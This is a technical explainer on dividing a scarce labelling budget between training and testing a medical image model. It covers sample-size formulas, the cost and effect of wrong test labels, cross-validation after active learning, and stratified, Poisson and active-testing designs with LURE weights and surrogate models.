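Medical statisticians have published detailed guidance on this kind of calculation. In *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)*, Riley, Snell and colleagues (2024) write that many studies that test a model on new patients are too small. A common rule of thumb is to include at least 100 patients who have the outcome and 100 who do not. Riley and colleagues consider this only a starting point. They recommend calculating the number of patients needed for each performance measure the study will report, and using the largest.

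Riley and colleagues' example is a model that predicts whether adults in hospital with Covid-19 will deteriorate. Whittle, Ensor and colleagues (2025), in *Extended sample size calculations for evaluation of prediction models*, apply the normal formula to the same model. They suggest a 95% interval no more than 10 points wide, and calculate that this would take 385 patients for accuracy and 933 for negative predictive value, the share of patients classed as safe who really are safe. Riley and colleagues calculate that checking whether the predicted risks match what happens to patients would take 949. A hospital that needs more than an accuracy figure should therefore treat the first table as a minimum, especially if it also cares about rare failures.

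The normal approximation can give too small a sample when the expected proportion is close to 1, as in one of Whittle and colleagues' calculations. They expect the model to identify 98.8% of the patients who deteriorate, and the formula gives a sample of 42 patients, 19 of whom would deteriorate. A model this good would catch all 19 about 80% of the time, and the exact interval would then run from 82% to 100%, nearly twice the intended width. This does no harm in their example, because the other measures require far more patients, but a hospital that did only this calculation would choose too small a sample. Whittle and colleagues recommend a better interval for proportions close to 0 or 1.

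### Why a test label can cost more than a training label

All these calculations assume that the test labels are correct. Purificato and colleagues call test labels "particularly expensive" because a reliable test can't tolerate the wrong labels that training can. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) gives the same explanation. Wrong labels may average out over many training examples, but in a test each label counts as the truth.

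*CheXpert* (Irvin, Rajpurkar and colleagues, 2019) shows how much more effort test labels can take than training labels. The researchers gathered 224,316 chest X-rays from Stanford Hospital, and a program produced the training labels by searching the radiologists' written reports for 14 findings. For the test set, five radiologists independently read each of the 500 examinations, and their majority vote determined the labels. That took 2,500 expert readings. Another three radiologists read every test examination so that the researchers could compare the model with human performance.

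The results support this division of labour. Irvin and colleagues also scored the program's labels against the radiologists' majority vote. On four of the five findings they examined, the model did at least as well as the program whose labels it had learned from, even when the researchers resolved every uncertain label in the program's favour. If the program had also supplied the test labels, the model would have been marked wrong wherever it was right and the program was wrong. Irvin and colleagues call an earlier X-ray collection "problematic" as a benchmark because a program had labelled its test set.

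Researchers still work this way. For *CXR-LT 2026 Challenge*, Dong, Lin and colleagues (2026) labelled 142,928 training X-rays from reports, and used radiologists' labels for the few thousand development and test images. To build one small test set of rare findings, two radiologists independently read 159 candidate images, and a third with 21 years of experience reviewed the 53 on which they disagreed. These 371 readings produced 79 usable test images, or 4.7 readings per usable image. Most test sets would need fewer readings per image than this one, which required a search for rare findings.

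### How wrong test labels distort the result

Suppose a share q of the test labels is wrong, and the mistakes are unrelated to the model's own. With two possible answers, the model scores a point when it and the label are both right, or both wrong:

measured accuracy = p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q

| Wrong test labels | Measured accuracy if the truth is 90% | Measured accuracy if the truth is 98% |
|---|---|---|
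| 2% | 88.4% | 96.1% |
| 5% | 86.0% | 93.2% |
| 10% | 82.0% | 88.4% |

Collecting more labels of the same quality does not remove the error that wrong labels cause. If the hospital measured a 90% accurate model on 3,458 scans with 5% wrong labels, it would expect a narrow interval of about 84.8% to 87.2%, which excludes the true accuracy. Wrong labels lower the measured accuracy of better models by more. In the TikTok study, a model that always gave the expert's answer would have scored only about 88% against the crowd's majority vote on the comments the expert checked.

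Wrong labels can also make a model look more accurate than it is. If the specialist and the model both miss the same faint signs of disease, the model's mistakes count as correct answers. When 5% of the labels are wrong, a model that is right on 90% of scans could score anywhere from 85%, if all the wrong labels fall on scans it gets right, to 95%, if they all match its errors.

Errors of this size are common. *BigO(Bench)* (2025) cites a 2021 estimate that an average of at least 3.3% of labels were wrong across ten widely used test sets, including 6% in ImageNet's validation set. Correcting the labels did not change how models ranked on the full ImageNet set, so wrong labels may affect comparisons between models less than estimates of their accuracy. In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025), Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues gave several language models questions from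 fifteen older benchmarks and inspected every question that at least one model got wrong. On most of the benchmarks, faulty questions or reference answers explained more than half of the apparent failures.

Having several specialists read each scan reduces the problem. If each specialist is wrong on 5% of scans, independently of the others, a majority vote of three is wrong on only 0.7%. The hospital can get the same result more cheaply by asking two specialists first and a third only when they disagree, because a third vote cannot change the outcome when the first two agree. This takes an average of 2.1 readings per scan.

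With 420 readings, the hospital could label 420 scans once or about 200 scans in this way. For a model with a true accuracy of 90%, the typical error of the estimate, including both bias and variance, would be about 4.3 points with single readings and 2.3 points with the smaller, cleaner test set. But if each reading counts as one label against the budget, the 139 test labels needed for a 5-point margin would take about 290 readings, nearly a third of the hospital's budget. The gain would also be smaller in practice, because specialists tend to misread the same difficult scans.

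More readings cannot help where there is no clear right answer. Philippov, Salman and colleagues (2026), in *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026*, asked three professional dictionary editors to check suspicious labels in a test of whether software can identify the intended meaning of a word. The researchers changed 211 labels by majority vote of the editors and removed 56 questions as unanswerable. On the hard questions, the editors agreed only moderately, scoring 0.54 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement rose when the researchers merged meanings that were hard to tell apart. The hospital could likewise save some readings by deciding beforehand what counts as disease in a borderline scan.

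## Dividing a label budget between training and testing

Each label the hospital sets aside for testing makes its model slightly worse but gives the hospital a better idea of how good the model is. *Active Learning for Biodiversity Monitoring* (2026), a review of active learning in ecology, recommends splitting the budget into training labels and evaluation labels and reporting the split, but gives no rule for how large each part should be. The best division depends on how quickly the model improves with more training labels and on what the hospital will do with the test result.

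### The trade-off in numbers

Suppose the model's error rate after training on n labels follows this invented learning curve:

error = 0.05 + 1/√n

The error falls quickly at first, then slowly, and never goes below 5%. Training on all 1,000 labels would bring it down to 8.2%, but the hospital would have no labels left to measure it. The table shows four ways to divide the labels. The last three columns give the chance that the test will show the error rate is below a given limit, meaning that the whole 95% Wilson interval lies below that limit.

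| Training labels | Test labels | True error | Standard error | Below 20% | Below 15% | Below 12% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 900 | 100 | 8.3% | 2.8 points | 93% | 54% | 15% |
| 700 | 300 | 8.8% | 1.6 points | over 99% | 89% | 36% |
| 500 | 500 | 9.5% | 1.3 points | over 99% | 96% | 40% |
| 300 | 700 | 10.8% | 1.2 points | over 99% | 91% | 17% |

Moving the first 100 labels from training to testing raises the true error only from 8.2% to 8.3%. Moving another 200 raises it by less than half a point and reduces the standard error of the test estimate from 2.8 points to 1.6. Moving the next 200 raises the true error by 0.7 points and reduces the standard error by only 0.3.

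The hospital might plan to use the model whatever the test shows, for example if it uses the model only to choose which scans the specialist reads first. In that case, it should put nearly all its labels into training to get the best model, and keep perhaps 100 to test for gross faults.

If the hospital must show that the error rate is below 15%, 100 test labels are too few. The model's error rate would be well below the limit, but the test would fail to show this almost half the time. Splitting the labels evenly between training and testing raises the chance of showing it to 96%, but the model then makes about one more error per 100 scans. If the limit is 12%, no division of the 1,000 labels gives the hospital a 50% chance, so it needs more labels or a better training method.

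### Deciding during the project

In practice, the hospital does not know its learning curve in advance. Gallitto, Englert and colleagues (2025), in *External validation of machine learning models*, propose choosing the split while the data come in. Under their method, researchers refit the model at regular intervals, such as after every ten new participants, and estimate its performance by cross-validation. They then calculate how likely the remaining participants are to give a conclusive test. They stop training when that chance is about to fall below the required level, or when more data would barely improve the model. They then freeze the model and publish it before collecting any test data. On the invented curve, a hospital that wanted a 90% chance of showing an error below 15% would stop training at just under 700 labels.

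Gallitto and colleagues estimate how much more data would help by extending the learning curve in a straight line from its latest slope, which exaggerates the gain. After 400 labels, a straight line would predict an error of 6.3% for the hospital at 1,000 labels, but the actual curve gives 8.2%. They report that in trials on four datasets, with over 3,000 participants in total, their rule found a good time to stop for any total budget. But their test only has to show that the model predicts better than chance. The hospital would have to put its own limit into the calculation, which would usually require more test labels.

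*Adapt or Calibrate?* (Khanmohammadi, Thind and Ghassemi, 2026) measures a similar trade-off for AI models that answer questions about medical images. It considers a hypothetical clinic that accepts an answer without review if the model's confidence score is above a threshold. The clinic wants a statistical guarantee that at most 20% of the accepted answers are wrong. It can use all its labels to find a safe threshold, or first use half of them to retrain the confidence score on local data.

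The better choice depended on the budget. With 500 labelled questions about CT, MRI and X-ray images, using them all to set the threshold let the clinic accept 48.7% of the answers from one model, Qwen3-VL-8B. Retraining the score first reduced this to 5.1%, because too few labels remained to prove a threshold safe. With 1,000 labels, retraining first raised the share from 54.1% to 64.9%. Khanmohammadi and colleagues also tried uneven splits across five models together. The best split gave a quarter of the labels to retraining when there were 500, and half when there were 1,000.

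Survey researchers who use an LLM to imitate people's answers must similarly divide the real answers they collect between fine-tuning the LLM and correcting the bias that remains. Ye, Zhao and Wang (2025), in *Fine-Tune, Then Rectify*, fit a learning curve to the fine-tuning results and calculate the division that gives the final estimate the lowest variance. To estimate average wine ratings, their method needed 48% to 54% fewer human labels than a plain average of human ratings needed for the same accuracy. *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data* (2025) reports that with 1,000 human responses, using 60% to 80% of them for correction gave the best trade-off. The hospital should not copy these percentages, because the survey researchers want an accurate average rather than a model to use. It could still fit a learning curve to its own early results.

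### Retraining on all the labels afterwards

After the test, the hospital can add the test labels to the training set and train a final model on all 1,000. With a 700/300 split and the invented curve, this lowers the error from 8.8% to 8.2%. But the test measured the earlier model, and no labels remain to test the final one.

Dobbin and Simon (2011), in *Optimally splitting cases for training and testing high dimensional classifiers*, looked for the split that best predicts the accuracy of this final model. They divide the expected squared error of the prediction into three parts:

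expected squared error = A + V + B

A is the variance in true accuracy between models trained on different samples of the same size. V is the sampling variance of the test. B is the squared bias from testing a model trained on fewer labels than the final one.

For the hospital's 700/300 split, the bias is 0.6 points and the standard error of the test is 1.6 points, so the typical error is about 1.7 points. This leaves out A, which was usually small in Dobbin and Simon's simulations. The typical error is 2.8 points for the 900/100 split and 1.9 for the 500/500 split. The typical error is smallest with about 630 training labels and 370 test labels, but it changes so little near that split that 700/300 is almost as good.

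Dobbin and Simon simulated linear classifiers for gene-expression data with 50 to 200 cases. The best share of cases to use for training was usually between 40% and 80%. Training on two-thirds worked well when there were at least 100 cases and the final model was more than 85% accurate. It worked less well on a real dataset of 131 brain tumours, where accuracy stopped improving after about 40 training cases. The best share for that dataset was 31%, and training on two-thirds added 2.2 points to the typical error.

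In Dobbin and Simon's simulations, the best split generally gave a larger share to training when the dataset was smaller, because a classifier needs a minimum number of cases to work. Khanmohammadi and colleagues found the opposite at small budgets. The results probably differ because Dobbin and Simon wanted an accurate estimate and had no pass mark. A guarantee also needs a minimum number of labels, and below that number the clinic can't accept any answers.

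The earlier test result is still useful after retraining. If more labels improve the model, the result will tend to understate the retrained model's accuracy slightly, by 0.6 points in the hospital's case. But this holds only on average, and the test's confidence interval doesn't apply to the retrained model. A hospital that has to prove its model's accuracy should use the model it tested, even if a retrained one would probably be a little better.

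### Using each label twice with cross-validation

If the hospital divided 1,000 random labelled scans into five folds for cross-validation, it would train five models on 800 scans each and test each model on the remaining 200. The error estimate would then be based on test results from all 1,000 scans. However, it would be an estimate for models trained on 800 scans, which have an expected error of 8.5%, while the final model would be trained on all 1,000 and have an expected error of 8.2%.

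Repeating the procedure with new random splits makes the estimate more precise. Eve, Varoquaux and Moreau (2026), in *Crossing the Validation Crisis*, start from a standard formula for the variance of an average over K random splits:

variance = σ²/K + τ(K − 1)/K

σ² is the variance of the result from one split. τ is the covariance between the results of two splits, which overlap because they come from the same data. More splits shrink the first term but not the second. A common approximation for τ suggests that there is little to gain after about five splits if each one tests on 20% of the data. Eve and colleagues found that the benefit lasted longer. On real data, 20 splits could be as precise as a single test set about 11 times the size. If the hospital achieved even a fivefold gain, the standard error from testing on 200 scans would fall from 2.0 points to 0.9.

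No number of splits gives the hospital a valid confidence interval for the exact model it will use. Eve and colleagues cite a proof that, in general, no simple formula based on the individual test losses gives an unbiased estimate of the variance. Repeated cross-validation is therefore better suited to comparing training methods than to proving that the hospital's model meets a limit.

### How active learning breaks cross-validation

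After active learning, the labelled points are no longer a random sample. Kottke and colleagues used an artificial problem to study how this affects cross-validation. Each point was a single number. The two classes were equally common and followed bell curves centred at −1.5 and 1.5, so the best possible classifier would be right about 93% of the time.

To see the effect of training on fewer labels, the researchers first compared 2-fold, 5-fold and 10-fold cross-validation on 20 labelled points, assigning the points to folds at random 50 times. They also tried leave-one-out cross-validation, which tests on each point in turn after training on the other 19. The 2-fold version trains on only ten points, and its average estimate was furthest from the accuracy of the classifier trained on all 20. Leave-one-out came closest, but it can divide the points in only one way, so repeating it does not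 show how much the estimate might vary.

In their main test, Kottke and colleagues compared five ways to estimate accuracy without buying more labels. They used 10, 30 or 50 labelled examples, chosen at random, close to the boundary between the classes (as in uncertainty sampling), or far from it.

| Method | How it works | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold cross-validation | Tests on the labelled points in rotation | Good with 50 random labels, but too low near the boundary |
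| Reweighted cross-validation | Gives less weight to points that were more likely to be chosen | Did not correct the bias near the boundary |
| Self-labelling | Lets the classifier label the pool, then cross-validates on both kinds of label | Too high with random labels, and did not correct the bias near the boundary |
| Average confidence | Averages the classifier's own predicted probabilities over the pool | Close near the boundary, but only because two errors cancelled |
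| Local label counts | Uses nearby labels to estimate a range of possible accuracies | Too low and very uncertain |

The study used one dataset and one set of labels for each condition, so it can't show how large the errors usually are. Still, a method that fails on such an easy problem is a poor basis for approving a medical model.

The failure of reweighting is surprising because the correct weights can be calculated if the selection rule picks points at random with set probabilities. *On the reusability of samples in active learning* (2022) explains that the correct weight for each point is the inverse of its selection probability. In the earlier example, half of the labelled scans were hard, compared with a tenth of the pool, so each easy scan gets a weight of 1.8 and each hard scan a weight of 0.2. With error rates of 5% on easy scans and 40% on hard ones, the estimate is 0.5 × 1.8 ×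 5% + 0.5 × 0.2 × 40%, which is the correct 8.5%.

The estimate becomes unstable when the labelled set contains very few easy scans. If only two of 100 labelled scans are easy, those two represent 90% of the pool, and a mistake on one of them adds 45 percentage points to the estimated error rate. Kouw (2017), in *Robust importance-weighted cross-validation under sample selection bias*, notes that large weights also make cross-validation choose poor hyperparameters, and adds a correction that makes the estimate more stable. No correction can help if the hospital always labels the 50 most uncertain scans, because the others then have no chance of being selected. In active learning, the labels in one fold influence which points end up in another, so the folds are not independent.

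If the hospital has a separate random test set, it can still calculate the split as above, using a learning curve for active learning. To measure progress along the way, it needs test labels earlier.

### Active testing while learning

In *Actively Testing Your Model While It Learns*, Yu, Shi and Yu (2023) spread the test labels over the whole project. In their main experiments, they began with 500 labelled images and ran 20 rounds of active learning. Each round added 500 training labels and then a "quiz" of 100 test labels.

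The method gives each unlabelled image a probability of selection, which is higher if the model's loss on that image is likely to be far from the average. It draws the quiz images with these probabilities and weights each one's loss by the inverse of its probability, so that images less likely to be chosen count for more. The weights correct for active selection, as does LURE, the levelled unbiased risk estimator that Kossen and colleagues use.

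A quiz result from round 3 does not describe the model in round 20, but the labels are still correct. The method therefore tests the current model on all the earlier quizzes again and combines the results. Quiz t gets the weight

v_t = (1/σ_t²) / Σ_s (1/σ_s²)

where σ_t² is the estimated variance of the result from quiz t, and the sum runs over all quizzes. For example, if two quizzes have standard errors of 2 and 4 points, their weights are 0.8 and 0.2, and the combined standard error is about 1.8 points.

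After each quiz, the method can also move 50 of the 100 labels into the training set, which Yu and colleagues call active feedback. It favours images with a high loss that differ from the existing training set, because the model can learn more from them. It also favours images with a high selection probability, because similar images are likely to remain in the test set. Yu and colleagues remove the chosen images from the test set and recalculate the weights. They acknowledge that choosing feedback by loss alone could still bias the estimate.

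They compared this with a version without feedback that received 50 extra training labels per round. Both versions trained on the same number of labels, but the one with feedback bought about 1,000 fewer in total. The table gives the results after 20 rounds. Its typical estimation error is the square root of the paper's mean squared error. The researchers measured the true loss on another 10,000 labelled images.

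| Images | True loss without feedback | True loss with feedback | Typical estimation error without feedback | Typical estimation error with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 0.22 | 0.19 | 0.036 | 0.043 |
| Clothing | 0.56 | 0.51 | 0.055 | 0.071 |
| Animals and vehicles | 1.55 | 1.53 | 0.079 | 0.081 |

Feedback slightly improved the models but made the estimates slightly less accurate. In all three cases, the improvement was smaller than the typical estimation error, so a project without the extra 10,000 labels could not have reliably detected it. Moving more labels, with 83% feedback instead of 50%, roughly tripled the typical estimation error for animals and vehicles.

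Without feedback, the estimates were more accurate than those from random test labels, but the comparison may not be fair. On the digits, the random method seems to have used only the latest 100 test labels, while the combined quizzes contained 2,000. Its typical error was 0.079. With 2,000 labels, an error that large would imply that the individual losses had a standard deviation of about 3.5, which is implausible for a model with an average loss of about 0.2. Some of the advantage therefore probably came from reusing old labels, which the random method could also do.

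Regular testing can help a project stop training earlier. An existing rule stops training when the model's predictions on unlabelled images stabilise. Yu and colleagues combined this rule with their risk estimates, and training on the digits stopped after an average of 11 rounds instead of 15. This would save about 2,400 labels, while accuracy fell from 94.5% to 94.1%. On the clothing images, the combined rule saved 3.6 rounds and lowered accuracy by 1.2 points. It saved no rounds on the images of animals and vehicles.

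These experiments used far more labels than the hospital can afford. Even the earliest results in the paper, after four rounds, required 2,900 labels. At that stage, feedback raised the typical estimation error on the digits from 0.05 to 0.12.

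## Choosing which test points to label

Suppose the hospital has finished its model and has 100 labels left to measure the model's error rate on its archive. Uniform sampling requires only a list of the scans and a random number generator. But it is as likely to pick a given clear scan as a given blurred one, even though the hospital could often guess which the model will misread. More elaborate designs use such guesses to choose which scans to label, then weight the results so that the estimate still describes the whole archive.

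### Stratified sampling

Stratified sampling divides the pool into groups, called strata, and draws a separate random sample from each. The hospital must be able to assign every scan to a stratum before anyone labels it. *TS-Neyman* (2026), a paper on dividing labels between strata, suggests grouping inputs by class, domain, subgroup or the model's confidence. The estimate is

R̂ = Σ_h (N_h/N) ℓ̄_h

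where N_h is the number of scans in stratum h, N is the size of the pool, and ℓ̄_h is the average loss on the labelled scans from that stratum. Because the weights N_h/N are the true shares of the pool, the estimate is unbiased however the hospital divides its labels, provided that every stratum gets at least one.

In the earlier example, the model is wrong on 5% of 18,000 easy scans and 40% of 2,000 hard ones, so its error rate is 8.5%. If the hospital can tell the two groups apart by looking at the images, it could divide 100 labels in several ways:

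| Design | Easy scans labelled | Hard scans labelled | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | about 90 | about 10 | 2.8 points |
| Stratified, in proportion to size | 90 | 10 | 2.6 points |
| Stratified, Neyman allocation | 80 | 20 | 2.5 points |
| Stratified, half each | 50 | 50 | 2.9 points |
| Stratified, mostly hard scans | 10 | 90 | 6.2 points |

A uniform sample contains ten hard scans on average, but it could easily contain seven or thirteen. Proportional allocation does slightly better because it always labels exactly ten.

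Neyman allocation, which dates from 1934, assigns labels to each stratum in proportion to N_h·S_h, the stratum's size times the standard deviation of its loss. For a 0-or-1 loss with error rate p, the standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)), which is 0.22 for the easy scans and 0.49 for the hard ones. The products are about 3,920 and 980, so the easy scans get four of every five labels. Uniform sampling would need 129 labels to be as precise.

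The gain is larger when error rates differ more between strata. If the model were wrong on 1% of 19,000 scans and 75% of the other 1,000, Neyman allocation would need 30% as many labels as uniform sampling to estimate the overall error rate with the same precision. *Classifier Risk Estimation under Limited Labeling Resources* (2016) cites two earlier studies in which stratified sampling generally estimated accuracy better than random sampling with the same number of labels.

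The hospital does not know the standard deviations in advance, and a bad guess can make Neyman allocation worse than uniform sampling, as the last two rows of the table show. In *A Framework for Efficient Model Evaluation through Stratification, Sampling, and Estimation* (2024), Neyman allocation greatly improved the estimates on some tasks but did worse than the baseline on others, where proportional allocation was more accurate. When a model trained on validation data similar to the test data predicted the losses, Neyman allocation always beat the baseline. Proportional allocation is therefore the safer choice for a hospital that has only a rough idea of where its model fails.

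Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation*, take a middle course. A smaller language model answers each test question ten times, and the method groups the questions by how much the answers differ in meaning. It then gives each stratum labels in proportion to

N_h · (√(p_h(1 − p_h)) + 0.75)

where p_h is the average share of the ten answers that agree with the most common one. The square root is never more than 0.5, so the added 0.75 stops the method from sampling one stratum at more than 1.67 times the rate of another. This gives up some of the possible gain in exchange for protection against a bad guess.

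### Importance sampling and Poisson sampling

Stratified sampling treats all the scans in a stratum alike, whereas importance sampling draws scans with probabilities proportional to their individual scores. The hospital therefore needs a score above zero for every scan in the pool.

For example, a model might be right on three points in a pool of four and wrong on the fourth. The losses are then 0, 0, 0 and 1, so the true mean loss is 0.25. The tester can afford two labels. With uniform sampling, the estimate is 0.5 if the sample includes the failing point, which happens half the time, and 0 otherwise. The estimate therefore has a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.25.

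Suppose the tester suspects the fourth point and gives the points scores of 1, 1, 1 and 3. Importance sampling draws the failing point with probability 1/2 and each of the others with probability 1/6. It weights each loss by 1/(Nq), where N is the number of points and q is the probability of drawing that point, so the failing point gets a weight of 1/(4 × 0.5), or 0.5. Two draws can include it twice, once or not at all, for estimates of 0.5, 0.25 or 0. The mean estimate is still 0.25, but its standard deviation falls to 0.18.

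These weights are correct only if the tester puts each point back after drawing it. In this example, the two draws land on the same point a third of the time and then reveal only one label. Repeats matter much less in a large pool. If the hospital made 300 draws from its 20,000 scans and moderately favoured the hard ones, about three draws would repeat an earlier scan.

Yilmaz, Hayes and colleagues (2021), in *Sample Efficient Model Evaluation*, recommend Poisson sampling instead. The tester makes a separate random decision for each point, including point n with probability b_n. The probabilities add up to the number of labels the tester wants on average, and the estimate weights each loss by the inverse of b_n:

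R̂ = (1/N) Σ ℓ_n/b_n, summed over the labelled points

With two labels on average, the scores 1, 1, 1 and 3 give inclusion probabilities of 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 and 1. The failing point is always in the sample, with a weight of 1, so the estimate is exactly 0.25 every time. The drawback is that the number of labels varies, here from one to four. If the hospital aimed for 300 labels, it would usually get between 266 and 334.

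Unlike importance sampling, Poisson sampling can include a point with certainty, and Yilmaz and colleagues show that this gives it a lower expected error. The two methods perform similarly when the labels cover a very small share of the pool. A point is certain to be included only when its score, multiplied by the number of labels, is at least the sum of all the scores. With the best scores for its easy and hard scans, the hospital would have to label about 8,800 scans before any scan was certain to be included. Poisson sampling is more useful for a smaller pool, or one in which a few points have very high scores.

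Yilmaz and colleagues also extend both methods to measures that are ratios, such as precision, the share of scans the model flags as diseased that really are. The best score for a scan depends on the measure. For precision, only the flagged scans matter, so labels on the others would be wasted. The tester can use the same sample to estimate several measures, but Yilmaz and colleagues found no better way to estimate a given measure than to choose the sample for it.

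### Active testing and the LURE weights

Yilmaz and colleagues choose the whole sample before anyone labels it. In active testing, the tester chooses one point at a time and can use the earlier labels to choose the next. If the first 50 labels show that the model often misreads scans from one old machine, the tester can raise the scores of the other scans from that machine. The tester never draws the same point twice, so the importance-sampling weights are no longer correct. Farquhar and colleagues derived the levelled unbiased risk estimator, LURE, for this situation:

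R̂_LURE = (1/M) Σ v_m L(f(x_m), y_m), summed over m = 1 to M

v_m = 1 + (N − M)/(N − m) · [ 1/((N − m + 1)·q_m) − 1 ]

Here N is the number of points in the pool, M is the total number of labels, x_m is the point the tester chose at draw m, and q_m is the probability of that choice.

Before draw m, the pool contains N − m + 1 unlabelled points, so a uniform draw would choose each with probability 1/(N − m + 1). The fraction in the brackets is therefore the uniform probability divided by the actual one. If the tester chose a point with twice the uniform probability, the fraction is 1/2, the bracket is −1/2, and the weight is below 1. A point that the tester was less likely to choose than a uniform draw would be gets a weight above 1. With uniform sampling, the bracket is always zero, so every weight is 1 and LURE is the ordinary average.

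The factor (N − M)/(N − m) reduces the correction when the tester labels much of the pool. If M equals N, the factor is zero and all the weights are 1, because the order of labelling doesn't matter once every point has a label. The factor would make little difference for the hospital, because with 300 labels and 20,000 scans it runs from 0.985 at the first draw to 1 at the last.

The formula comes from estimating the pool's total loss afresh at each draw. The tester already knows the losses of the m − 1 labelled points and has to estimate only the rest. Dividing the new point's loss by q_m gives an unbiased estimate of the rest, so

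a_m = (1/N) [ sum of the earlier losses + L_m/q_m ]

is an unbiased estimate of the pool's average loss, where L_m is the loss at draw m. A plain average of a_1 to a_M is also unbiased, but it counts early points more than late ones, because their losses appear again in every later term. LURE uses a weighted average of these estimates instead, with weights that make the expected value of v_m equal to 1 at every draw. Under a mild condition, Farquhar and colleagues prove that this levelling lowers the variance.

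With the four points and the scores 1, 1, 1 and 3, there are only three kinds of outcome:

| Order of the draws | Probability | Unweighted average | LURE weights | LURE estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failing point, then another | 1/2 | 0.50 | 2/3 and 1 | 0.33 |
| Another, then the failing point | 3/10 | 0.50 | 4/3 and 5/9 | 0.28 |
| Two others | 1/5 | 0 | 4/3 and 5/3 | 0 |

In the second row, for example, the tester first draws one of the three correct points, each with probability 1/6, or 1/2 in total. The remaining scores are 1, 1 and 3, so the tester draws the failing point next with probability 3/5. At the second draw, (N − M)/(N − m) is 2/2, so the failing point's weight is 1/(3 × 3/5), or 5/9. The correct point's loss is zero, so the estimate is half of 5/9, or 5/18.

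The unweighted average has a mean of 0.8 × 0.5, or 0.40, because the tester finds the failing point too often. The LURE estimate has a mean of 0.5 × 0.333 + 0.3 × 0.278, which is 0.25. Its standard deviation is about 0.13, compared with 0.25 for uniform sampling and 0.18 for importance sampling with the same scores.

This gain depends on the tester suspecting the right point. If the score of 3 belongs to one of the correct points instead, LURE still has a mean of 0.25, but its standard deviation rises to 0.32, which is higher than that of uniform sampling. The occasional draws that find the failing point then carry large weights, so the estimate can reach 0.83. The weights remove the bias caused by any set of non-zero scores, but only good scores reduce the variance.

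### Why the ideal is to follow the loss

Farquhar and colleagues prove that LURE is exact if the tester draws points in proportion to their true losses. Suppose three points have losses of 1, 3 and 6, which add to 10. The tester would draw them with probabilities of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6. Dividing the loss by the probability gives 10 whichever point the tester draws, so one label is enough to calculate the total. In the four-point example, the tester would always draw the failing point first, so the estimate would always be 0.25.

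Nobody can carry out this ideal test, because the tester would need to know the losses already. It does show what a good score should do. Kossen and colleagues approximate the loss with a surrogate model, a second model that predicts the missing labels. For each unlabelled point, the surrogate gives a probability π(y|x) for every possible label y, and the tester computes the loss that the tested model would have on average if those probabilities were right:

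q ∝ E_π[ L(f(x), y) ]

For squared error, this becomes

q ∝ (f(x) − μ)² + s²

where μ is the surrogate's average prediction and s² is its variance. Suppose the hospital's model measures a tumour as 20 mm wide, while the surrogate predicts 23 mm with a standard deviation of 4 mm. The score is 3² + 4², or 25. If the surrogate had also predicted 20 mm, with a standard deviation of 2 mm, the score would be 4. The variance has to include both the noise in the labels and the surrogate's lack of knowledge about unfamiliar scans.

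Cross-entropy is a loss for models that predict probabilities. It is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct label, so it punishes confident mistakes heavily. The score is then

q ∝ −Σ_y π(y|x) log f(x)_y

If the model gives a scan a 99% probability of disease and the surrogate gives 60%, the score is 1.85. If both give 99%, it is 0.056. The tester would be 33 times as likely to choose the scan on which the two models disagree.

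For accuracy, the loss is 0 or 1, and the score is the surrogate's probability that the model's answer is wrong:

q ∝ 1 − π(y*|x)

where y* is the label that the tested model predicts. The scores for the same two scans are 0.4 and 0.01.

Kossen and colleagues describe the expected loss as the best possible score when the labels are uncertain, but this is wrong for a loss that varies unpredictably. Ashouritaklimi, Kilian and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Active Testing*, use the root-mean-square loss instead:

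q ∝ √( E_π[ L(f(x), y)² ] )

Suppose the surrogate correctly gives each of the hospital's easy scans a 5% chance of being misread and each hard scan a 40% chance. If the tester chooses scans in proportion to their expected loss, a hard scan is eight times as likely to be chosen as an easy one, and 47 of 100 labels go to hard scans. The tester finds more errors than with uniform sampling, but each error on an easy scan now has a weight of 1.7. These two effects cancel, so the standard error is 2.8 points, the same as for uniform sampling. With the root-mean-square rule, a hard scan is only 2.8 times as likely to be chosen as an easy one, 24 labels go to hard scans, and the standard error is 2.5 points.

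That is no better than Neyman allocation with the same two groups. Active testing does better than stratified sampling only when the surrogate distinguishes between scans within a group, or when labels collected during the test show where the model fails.

### What makes a good surrogate

The easiest surrogate to obtain is the tested model itself, but Kossen and colleagues advise against using it. For squared error, the term (f(x) − μ)² is then always zero, so only the model's uncertainty affects the score. A scan that the model misclassifies with 99% confidence gets a low score, although its cross-entropy loss is among the highest in the pool. If that scan is sampled anyway, its large loss also gets a large weight.

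Kossen and colleagues tested this with a neural network trained on only 250 pictures of clothing. When the network acted as its own surrogate, active testing was less accurate than uniform sampling. The best surrogate they tried was a random forest, which combines many simple decision trees and works very differently from a neural network. The tester mainly needs a surrogate that makes different mistakes from the network, so the forest did not have to be more accurate. In another experiment, an ensemble of five small networks was a better surrogate than one larger network.

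The surrogate can also learn from the test labels. Kossen and colleagues recommend retraining it whenever new labels arrive, unless retraining takes a lot of compute or the test labels are few compared with the training set. Although the tested model must stay fixed, the surrogate can change at any time because each LURE weight uses the selection probability from its own draw.

Retraining is impractical when the surrogate is a large language model. *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models* (Berrada, Kossen and colleagues, 2025) instead puts a few randomly chosen labelled examples into the surrogate's prompt and leaves the surrogate unchanged for the rest of the test. The surrogate could be much smaller than the tested model. Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters worked as a surrogate for the version with 70 billion, and the small Gemma 3 model, from a different family, worked well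 on a harder set of questions. The testers could also choose questions by the surrogate's uncertainty alone, so they needed to run the tested model only on the questions they had labelled.

With a fixed surrogate, the hospital can also draw the whole list of scans in advance and give it to the specialist in one batch, because the scores do not depend on the new labels.

### Why active-learning rules do not carry over

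If the hospital already has software that chooses training scans, the same rule may not suit testing, because it is designed to pick scans whose labels will improve the model, rather than those whose labels will make the estimate more precise.

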